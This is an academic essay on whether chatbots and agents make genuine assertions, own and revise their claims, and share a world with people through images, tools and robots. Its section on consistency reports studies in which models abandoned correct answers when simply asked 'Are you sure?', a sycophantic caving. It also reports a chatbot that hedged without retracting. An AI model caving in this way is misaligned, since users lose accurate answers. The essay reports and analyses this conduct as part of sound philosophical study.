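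Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, kept score of a real conversation with the chatbot Claude Sonnet. When asked in November 2025 whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, Claude opposed a ban, partly because these products could provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad asked it to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting". It replied that the concerns were serious and strengthened the case for regulation, but still opposed a ban. Muhammad then asked it to suppose that long-term studies had found the products made people more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. Claude said this would contradict the benefits it had described and make a ban easier to defend, but it never said its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what a revision would involve without fully making one.

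This seems a little harsh. Muhammad had stipulated the studies, and "If that were so, I would have to reconsider" is a correct response to a supposition. Muhammad also tested only one conversation, and accepts that many people would hedge in the same way. Muhammad thinks the important difference is that other people can later remind a person of what she said and hold her to the revision. With Claude, it is mostly the reader who connects the answers into the record of a single speaker.

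Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the ability to adjust to norms, from norm-responsibility, which includes recognising that the norms bind oneself. In Leighton's view, chatbots have only norm-sensitivity. To show norm-responsibility, a model would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says next, and resolve any conflict by defending, revising or retracting something. Leighton says the missing self-awareness is a conceptual matter that better training won't fix, but also that the argument concerns only current designs. The three requirements fit the claim about current designs better, because at least the last two are things future systems could do.

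There is some evidence about the first. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted an unrelated word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also planted activity associated with the word earlier in the model's processing, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for saying it. The model therefore seemed to check its words against its earlier internal activity, though planted activity could lead it to the wrong answer. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) stresses that this sort of introspection is highly unreliable. Introspection also falls short of owning a claim, because a speaker can know that she meant to say something and still ignore its consequences.

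### Consistency in experiments

Models have often withdrawn claims too readily. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten models classification tasks and then challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Such a question gives no reason to think an answer is wrong, so a speaker who was tracking the reasons for and against its claims would have kept most of its correct answers. Withdrawing a claim is evidence of answerability only if the speaker would have kept the claim when the challenge gave no good reason to withdraw it.

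In another experiment, from 2025, Laban and colleagues split the instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems into pieces, and revealed one piece per message to 15 models. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The wording of the pieces explained little of the drop, because the models did about 95% as well as with the original instructions when all the pieces came in a single message. The models tended to propose a full solution too early and then rely on it after new information had made it unsuitable, which is similar to recommending the cream after giving up the reason for it.

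Neither experiment tests exactly what happens in the ringworm case, where a model withdraws a claim for a good reason and then has to answer a question that depended on it. The models are also older than those of late 2026. But the task is demanding for any system whose work builds on its own earlier claims. Suppose an agent discovers that an assumption was false after basing 20 steps on it. If it revises each step correctly 95% of the time, and success on one step doesn't affect the others, the probability that it revises all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

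People don't always stop relying on a corrected claim either. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a cupboard had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire. So if a model sometimes keeps relying on a claim it has withdrawn, that alone doesn't show that it makes no commitments. Muhammad replies that human lapses happen within a practice that can repair them later, which requires some record that outlasts the conversation.

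### Memory between sessions

If the user closes the conversation after the chatbot apologises, the same model may tell her next week that every ring-shaped rash is ringworm. Leighton takes such repetitions to show that the model never really revised its claim. Many chatbots can now keep notes between sessions, but Leighton objects that "retrieval is not ownership". A note is just more text in the model's input, and the model may repeat or contradict it depending on the rest of the input.

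Still, people also rely on notes. A doctor may find a note in her own handwriting that a patient reacts badly to penicillin, and not remember writing it. She owns the claim in the sense that she acts on it, trusts it over her first thought and corrects it if it turns out to be wrong. An agent could treat a file the same way, but having the file doesn't show that it does, so we would have to observe how the agent uses it.

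Early tests found that such memories were unreliable. In 2024 Di Wu and colleagues published LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversation histories between users and assistants. Some questions concerned facts that later changed, such as the user's address. The accuracy of commercial assistants and models that could take in very long texts fell by about 30% when they had to remember information across sustained interactions. The test mainly measured how well systems kept track of what users had said, so a system could do well on it while forgetting its own claims.

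Developers could try to make a correction permanent by changing the model's weights. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested several methods for doing this on 5,000 changes of fact, and checked whether the consequences of each fact changed too. For example, a model that is taught that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. In the models they tested, methods that altered the weights often failed to carry such consequences through. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, although that correction is less lasting.

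Memory also affects what counts as the speaker. A popular model has a vast number of conversations at once, and may tell one user that a rash is ringworm while telling another, with the same symptoms, that it isn't. If the model is the speaker, it constantly contradicts itself. Treating each conversation as a separate speaker removes the contradiction, but then no speaker lasts long enough to be held to very much. Keeping notes for a user across conversations creates a longer-lasting speaker, at least for that user.

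### Who answers for a chatbot's claims

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. This was false, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

Leighton would divide responsibility for such mistakes among the people involved. Developers would answer for how they trained a model and whether they disclosed its limits, the companies that deploy it would answer for where they use it and with what safeguards, and users would answer for how far they rely on it without checking. Leighton warns that if we treat chatbots as responsible speakers, developers and companies could evade their own responsibility, much as Air Canada tried to.

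The airline could be said to have made the false claim through its chatbot, as a company makes claims through a spokesperson. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. Sambrotta reports the objection that, in a typical exchange, a chatbot speaks for no clearly identifiable person or body. Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline, but a general-purpose chatbot that interprets a poem for a student does not obviously speak for anyone. Others have suggested that chatbots make "proto-assertions", as small children do, or that users play a game of make-believe in which they treat the output as somebody's claim. Sambrotta finds make-believe the most illuminating of these ideas and describes the outputs as "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody to anything.

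The tribunal could decide who owed Moffatt money without deciding whether the chatbot had made a judgement. If a human employee had given Moffatt the same advice, the airline might also have had to pay, but the employee would still have been the one who got the policy wrong. Here, no employee judged that Moffatt could apply after his trip. So either the chatbot misjudged the policy, or it produced a false statement that nobody had judged to be true.

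Fenoglio argues that a system can't undertake commitments just by becoming more capable. Undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences if they withdraw your entitlement. Because this is a position and not an ability, evidence about a model's behaviour can't establish that the model has it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

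This explains well why chatbots did not become legally responsible as they improved, but it is less convincing as an account of judgement. Courts have sometimes refused to hear witnesses because of their sex or religion. A woman excluded by such a rule loses her standing in court but can still judge what she saw. Fenoglio could answer that she still has standing among her family and neighbours, who argue with her and hold her to her word. But if informal standing is enough, the sceptic has to explain what is missing when users argue with a chatbot. The most likely answer is that nothing happens to the chatbot when it loses the argument.

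### Sanctions and something to lose

Several publishers' bodies ruled that ChatGPT could not be an author because it "cannot take responsibility", but allowed that it might still contribute to research. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, thinks this position is unstable because using language requires taking responsibility for what one says, so a system that can't do so is not a language user at all. Sambrotta adds that holding someone responsible involves teaching her through praise, blame, reward and punishment, and that today's machines can't appreciate any of these because they can't suffer or enjoy anything. John Haugeland made a similar complaint in 1979, writing that computers "don't give a damn".

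In 2023, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set out two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that base models fail the first requirement, and that chatbots whose training rewards accuracy may meet it but fail the second.

Whether they are right about the second depends on what counts as a sanction. Arai and Tsugawa count negative ratings in training as sanctions, and these ratings change what a model says. But recalibrating a thermometer also changes its readings, and that is a repair rather than a punishment. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom distinguishes punishments such as a beating from sanctions that only change someone's standing, such as losing the right to attend a festival. When a user stops believing a chatbot, its standing with her changes, even though it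 loses nothing it values.

A speaker probably does not need to have something to lose every time she makes a claim. A dying doctor who no longer cares about her reputation can still tell a nurse that a patient has shingles, and she is either right or wrong. But she did care once, and that may be how she learned to answer for her diagnoses. A chatbot has no such past, unless its training counts as one.

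A hospital could give an agent some standing of its own by letting it order tests only as long as its diagnoses proved accurate. After a run of errors, the agent would lose this permission, and training could lead it to check its claims more carefully to avoid this. Sambrotta would presumably deny that the loss was a punishment unless the agent cared about it. The loss would be a sanction in Brandom's broader sense, though the hospital would still have to answer to the patients.

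## Sharing surroundings through conversation, images and tools

If two nurses disagree about a mark on a patient's leg, they can both look at it again. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that we can speak literally of beliefs only where something like this is possible. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then gets the same answer from a question-answering system built on a language model. Bob could check a map, ask someone who knows the region or argue the matter out with Alice, and they would both accept the result. Shanahan's argument about the system is roughly this:

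1. A belief about the world we share must be open to revision in the light of evidence from that world.
2. A language model by itself has no access to anything it could measure its words against, and no means of checking them with other speakers.
3. So a model by itself believes nothing, whatever mechanisms it has developed for predicting text.
4. A larger system that contains a model might have beliefs, depending on how much contact with the world the rest of the system provides.

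Shanahan thought human feedback training made little difference, because the result was still a model of what people write, shifted towards what raters approve of. He found it more tempting to attribute beliefs to a system that looked things up in Wikipedia and corrected itself. He still resisted, because a person such as Alice looks things up as a member of a community of speakers who share a world and an evolutionary history. He was less reluctant to attribute beliefs to an imaginary system that guessed what an image showed, checked its guesses and retrained itself to stop making false ones. He thought whether a robot could have beliefs depended on the details.

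A shared evolutionary history and an ability to revise beliefs are different kinds of reason for saying that something has beliefs. An alien unrelated to us could look at the same map as Alice and admit that it had been wrong about Burundi. Shanahan explained that he was asking whether we would still want to use words such as "belief" once we knew how a system worked. Our common history with Bob is relevant to that question because it helps us predict a great deal about him from one remark. It is less clear why a system would need that history to be right or wrong about where Burundi is.

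### Four arrangements compared

In Davidson's triangle, two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other. *AI in society* (2022) applies the triangle to teams of people and machines. It calls this pattern of responses "convergent cause" and suggests that machines can take part in it to different degrees.

| Arrangement | What both parties respond to | Can either find the other mistaken? | What settles a disagreement |
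|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat about a rash | The user's description; only she can see the rash | The user can, by looking; the chatbot can notice conflicting statements or ask her to check something | Another look, which only the user can take |
| Photograph of the rash | The photograph; only the user can see and touch the skin | Yes, about anything the photograph shows | The photograph or, for anything it leaves out, the user's leg |
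| Agent and programmer with a failing test | The output of the same program | Yes, because either can run the program | Another run, if the question is what the program does |
| Robot and person in a room | Objects in the room, through different senses | Yes, as far as the robot's sensors and use of language allow | Moving closer, picking the object up or trying the action |

In the text chat, the chatbot depends on the user for information about her leg, but it can ask her to find out more. Suppose she is sure that she has a heat rash. The chatbot asks her to press a clear glass against it, and the spots don't fade. She now has evidence that she was wrong and may need urgent help. The chatbot helped to reveal her error by prompting a test she would not otherwise have done, though it relied on her to see the result.

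In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson thinks that a model's dependence on people's senses is enough to connect its words to our world. Denson is replying to Beatrice Fazi, who holds that a language model constructs its own coherent world and does not refer to ours. Davidson argued in 1974 that we can identify disagreements with other speakers only if we assume they mostly talk about the same things we do. Denson applies this to chatbots. If a chatbot puts Burundi north of Rwanda, we can call this a mistake only because we take the rest of its output to be about the same countries.

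This argument is about how people interpret a chatbot, and Denson accepts that they do so without attributing beliefs to it. Davidson would probably have objected, because he thought that interpreters have to work out a speaker's meaning and beliefs together. But even if Denson can separate the two, it follows only that the chatbot's sentence about Burundi is false, not that the chatbot has made a false judgement.

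A photograph gives the chatbot information that the user hasn't put into words. If she describes the patch as smooth and the picture shows scales, the chatbot can correct her. Shanahan worried that such systems might respond to the wrong part of a picture, for example by saying "dog" because they detected a kennel. A medical chatbot might similarly call a patch suspicious because of a ruler beside it, if doctors tend to put rulers next to marks that worry them. He concluded that these systems had learned only a correlation between images and words, whereas our words have a causal connection to things. But the patch does cause a pattern in the photograph, and that pattern affects the chatbot's answer. It is still uncertain which part of the pattern matters, but the user can investigate by removing the ruler and sending another photograph.

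Two parties can also look at the same picture and misunderstand each other's remarks about it. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tests whether models that process images can detect such misunderstandings between people. It uses 128 conversations in which one person guides another along a route, although their maps differ slightly. For 13,077 expressions, such as "the parked van", the data record which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener had in mind. The models had to judge whether the two landmarks matched, and some overestimated how much the two people shared. The landmarks matched 72.1% of the time, so a model that always answered "yes" would be right that often without detecting any misunderstandings.

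### A failing test

Suppose a programmer and an agent are working on software for a clinic. One function rounds changes in a patient's dose to whole milligrams. The programmer believes that halves should be rounded away from zero, so an increase of 2.5 should become 3 and a cut of 3.5 (−3.5) should become −4. She has written a test for each case. The function uses Python's standard rounding command, which passes the second test but fails the first because it rounds 2.5 to 2.

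The programmer thinks the function always rounds halves down. This would explain both results, since −4 is lower than −3.5. The agent replies that Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, which would also explain them. The two explanations predict different results for 3.5, so the agent runs the function on that number. It returns 4, so the programmer was wrong.

The agent then writes a new version that adds 0.5 and rounds down, and it reports that both tests should now pass. The programmer suspects that cuts will come out wrong. The new version correctly turns 2.5 into 3, but it fails the second test, so the agent was wrong this time. Adding 0.5 to −3.5 gives −3, which rounding down leaves unchanged.

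| What they run | Programmer's prediction | Agent's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original function on 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| New function on 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New function on −3.5 | −3 | −4 | −3 |

The agent repairs the function by rounding the size of the change and then restoring the minus sign. Both tests pass.

This case has much of what Davidson's triangle requires. The programmer and the agent respond to output from the same run of the program, though the programmer reads it on a screen and the agent receives it as tokens. Each acted on what the other had written and made a prediction that failed, and neither could change the result by insisting they were right. The agent can also change the code and see whether the output changes, unlike a model that only reads an old log.

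The agent may only be agreeing with its partner. As with deference, a wrong correction would help to test this. If the programmer insisted that the failing test had passed, an agent that was keeping track of the program would run the test again or point to the result. Even that wouldn't prove that the agent had concepts, because on Verheggen's reading of Davidson, only speakers who already mean something by their words can triangulate in the full sense.

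Running the program also shows only what the function does, not what it should do. Suppose the clinic's pharmacist sees the tests and says that a cut of 3.5 should become a cut of 3, because the clinic prefers to reduce doses cautiously. Then the second test was wrong, and the version that failed it had given the right answer. More runs would not have revealed this, so somebody had to ask the pharmacist. Test results have the same limitation when developers use them as rewards in training.

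### A robot in the room

A robot can respond to things that nobody has described to it. In 2022 Michael Ahn and colleagues presented SayCan, a system that uses a language model to help control a robot. If a user asks the robot to clean up a spill, the model rates how useful various steps would be, such as finding a sponge. A separate component uses the robot's sensors to estimate whether each step is feasible, and the system multiplies the two scores. If wiping with a towel scores 0.8 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, its combined score is 0.08. If finding a sponge scores 0.6 and 0.9, its combined score is 0.54, so the robot goes to find the sponge.

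The person and the robot both respond to the sponge, and a failed attempt to pick it up can show that the robot was wrong about where it was. But Shanahan pointed out that language has a very small role in this system. The user gives instructions and the robot describes its actions. The language model learned from text, not by talking to people while doing things with them. The sensors also affect only which step the system chooses, not the model's rating of how useful each step is.

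Sensors alone are not enough for concepts. *AI in society* considers a robot vacuum cleaner that reports "dirt" whenever it sucks some up. The vacuum cleaner does not distinguish soil from crumbs or fur, and more sensitive sensors would not give it the concept of dirt, because that concept depends on others, such as cleanliness and the difference between indoors and outdoors. A language model can connect "dirt" with "clean" and "outdoors", but it lacks the vacuum cleaner's contact with dirt. Putting both in one machine would not be enough to give it the concept unless what the sensors detected could affect what the model wrote about dirt.

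A 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues connected words and objects more closely. An artificial learner explored a simulated room and received a sentence such as "This is a dax" when it looked at an unfamiliar object. The researchers then moved everything to random positions, told the learner to pick up a dax, and rewarded it for picking up the right object. It learned to use a new name after a single exposure. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that its words referred to objects in the simulated room. The arrangement is one-sided as triangulation, though, because the learner could pick up the wrong object but had no way to challenge the name it had received.

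### Predicting recordings of human experience

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to be about the world. Part of their case is the thought experiment described earlier, in which implants record everything people see, hear and do. They call the implant a sensorigraph and the network trained on its recordings an S-model. By predicting one short clip after another, the S-model could extend a recording of somebody's afternoon indefinitely, much as a language model continues a story. It might generate a convincing football match that never took place, including the sound of the crowd and the feel of kicking.

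They also discuss CLIP, a real model whose training made the vectors of matching pictures and captions more alike and those of mismatched pairs less alike. They argue that this training didn't give CLIP's states the function of getting facts right, which human feedback may give a chatbot's states. SayCan controls a robot, but nobody trained its language model on whether the robot succeeded. The examples in its prompt also taught it to produce goals, which a robot fulfils by changing the world to fit them, rather than factual statements, which are wrong if they don't fit the world.

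The claim that images and bodies are not *necessary* relies mainly on the argument from human feedback, which is stronger for some topics than for others. The claim that they are not *sufficient* is also weaker than it looks. If the S-model predicts that a ball will go into the net and the next clip shows it hitting the post, the prediction is wrong because of where the ball went. When a language model predicts "net" and the next word is "post", the prediction is wrong because of what somebody wrote, and the writer may have been lying or making up a story. A sensorigraph would also record films and hallucinations, but most of its recordings would depend on what actually happened.

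Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree. But they also suggest that predicting Othello moves can give a model states about positions on a board. If so, predicting the flight of a ball could probably give it states about balls.

Even so, the S-model doesn't triangulate with anyone. The people who wear the implants never learn what it predicts, and it cannot prompt them to look again. The agent working on the failing test has no camera or body, but it has a partner and a program that they can both examine. So a system doesn't seem to need a body to share a world of programs with someone. For rashes, somebody or something has to look at the skin, but the user could do this for the system.

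### How a scene can affect the choice of a word

These arrangements can work only if the surroundings influence which words a model produces. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how this influence develops during training. They trained small base models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from his mother. Every word had two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so at first nothing linked the "book" in a scene to the "book" in speech.

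To test a model, Wu and colleagues gave it a scene and an unfinished remark. In one example, a child asks for a new book and then says "I love this". They compared the probability of the spoken word "book" after this scene with its probability when the scene contained a toy instead. Their measure was

G = the average of ln(P(word | matching scene) / P(word | other scene)).

If "book" has a probability of 0.2 after the book scene and 0.05 after the toy scene, the comparison scores ln 4, or about 1.4. A score of 0 means the scene made no difference. The researchers averaged the scores over 100 common nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as substitutes. They trained each kind of model five times.

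The matching scene made the right word more predictable, and how often the two tokens occurred together could not fully explain this. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, where certain attention heads carried information from the object in the scene to the place where the model was about to produce a word. In one case, the scene was a child painting a horse, and the remark began "my favorite animal is the". A single head carried the information that made "horse" more likely. The researchers did not find the effect in LSTMs, an older type of network that compresses everything it has processed into a running summary.

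A note about a book is still text, so this experiment shows only how one kind of token comes to influence another. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the notes with photographs, which a network trained only on images had converted into vectors, and found a similar pattern. Photographs bring the models closer to contact with things, but the models learned from finished conversations between other people. They learned to use the surroundings when choosing a word, but never had to find out whether a listener had understood it.

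### Checking that both mean the same thing

People often check whether they have understood each other. In an example from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), a student says that she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, and her English teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" In the teacher's place, GPT-3.5 instead congratulated the student on her big responsibility. The paper uses "grounding" in the communicative sense of establishing that speakers understand each other.

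They took 100 conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and requests for donations to charity. Whenever it was the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turn, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to identify follow-up questions, acknowledgements such as "I see", and requests for clarification. The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each, first for people and then for GPT-3.5:

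| Setting | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9, 10.8 | 12.9, 1.1 | 3.1, 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0, 11.6 | 16.6, 5.7 | 3.8, 0.6 |
| Requests for donations | 8.2, 1.7 | 6.1, 1.8 | 0.3, 0 |

The team calculated that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain these acts. When GPT-3.5 did ask or acknowledge something, it often did so at a different point in the conversation than the person had.

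In the emotional support conversations, a different prompt closed part of the gap by raising the share of GPT-3.5's messages with follow-up questions to 42.3%, well above people's rate. But requests for clarification rose only to 1.2%, and their timing matched that of people's requests no better than chance. Getting the model to ask more questions was apparently easier than getting it to detect when something was unclear.

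Shaikh and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences reduces this kind of checking. That would make sense if raters like answers that get straight to the point. In one of their comparisons, though, preference training reduced a Mistral model's follow-up questions from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages but increased its acknowledgements from 12.1% to 19.1%.

These models were from 2023, and each wrote one message at a time in a conversation between two people, so none had to deal with a misunderstanding it had caused. How often a model checks is also an imperfect measure, because constant checking would be irritating. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) presents 1,740 tasks in four groups of nearly equal size. One group requires no checking, so a model cannot do well just by asking a question every time.

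### Agreement among models

Perhaps models could be partners for one another and set a standard without any people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of models could at least arrive at a shared convention. A typical run had 24 simulated players, all using the same language model. In each game, two randomly chosen players each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. A player's prompt described its last five games but did not mention that the player belonged to a group.

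With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 players also reached agreement. In one version with only two letters, players repeated their first choice 99.4% of the time if it had succeeded and switched 97.3% of the time if it had failed. Some letters won more often than others, even when the players had shown no preference for them in their first game.

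Ashery and colleagues then introduced players who always chose a rival letter. With one model, one such player in 48 (2%) could make the whole group switch to that letter. With another model, it took 16 out of 24 (67%).

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that such behaviour could come from the training data. The naming game is well known, and a model trained on descriptions of it might reproduce the expected result. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the players had to adapt to choices they encountered during the game, and that players relying only on memory would have ignored those choices and converged on a predetermined letter. Both sides may be partly right, since the models could have learned from text that it makes sense to repeat whatever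 worked, but not what their partners would choose.

The letters in this game don't stand for anything. A player who chooses Q while the other 23 choose M loses points, but once a stubborn minority has converted everyone to Q, choosing M loses points instead. Agreement can set the standard for arbitrary matters like these, such as which side of the road people drive on, but a patient with shingles still has shingles even if 24 models agree to call it a heat rash.

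Copies of the same model are also poor checks on one another. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If the judges are instead copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

In the Talking Heads experiment, which Luc Steels began in 1999, artificial players controlled cameras aimed at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. One player produced a word for a shape, the other indicated which shape it matched to the word, and both adjusted their vocabularies depending on whether the match was correct. The players' agreement determined which word went with which category, but it did not affect the shapes on the whiteboard.

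### Contact that leaves the weights unchanged

A sceptic might reply that a single encounter makes no lasting difference to a trained model, because its weights normally stay the same when a chatbot examines a photograph or an agent runs a failing test. If content depends on a history of learning or selection, as some theories hold, the encounter may come too late to affect what the model's internal states represent.

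Coelho Mollo and Millière answered in 2023 that a model can learn within a conversation. They cited research suggesting that this resembles gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights in training. A simple case shows how that is possible. Suppose a system has to work out how y depends on x from two examples. When x is 1, y is 2, and when x is 2, y is 4. If it uses the formula y = wx and starts with w = 0, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 changes w by

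0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2.

For x = 3, the system then predicts 2 × 3 = 6. A simplified form of attention can reach the same answer by comparing the new x with those in the examples:

0.2 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 6.

Each product in round brackets measures how closely the new x matches an old one, which determines how much that example's y contributes. The examples have the same effect as a step of training, although no weight has changed. This equivalence is exact for simplified attention and simple tasks, so it doesn't prove that chatbots learn from conversations this way, but it does show that a system can learn from examples while its weights stay fixed.

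In the clinic, the agent might have known from its training text how Python rounds halves, but not that this clinic rounds cuts cautiously. If the pharmacist explains the rule and the agent later rounds a cut of 6.5 down to 6, it is applying something it learned in the conversation. If it rounds up to 7, it has made a mistake by the pharmacist's standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that such learning is quite unlike the human case because it does not last. But forgetting something later doesn't show that it was never learned, as with the man with amnesia who defers to his doctor.

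This reply works best for what the agent learns during a conversation. The agent could use the pharmacist's explanation only because it had already learned in training to use words such as "dose" and "cut". If those words were not about anything for the agent when the session began, a single correction about rounding probably did not change that.
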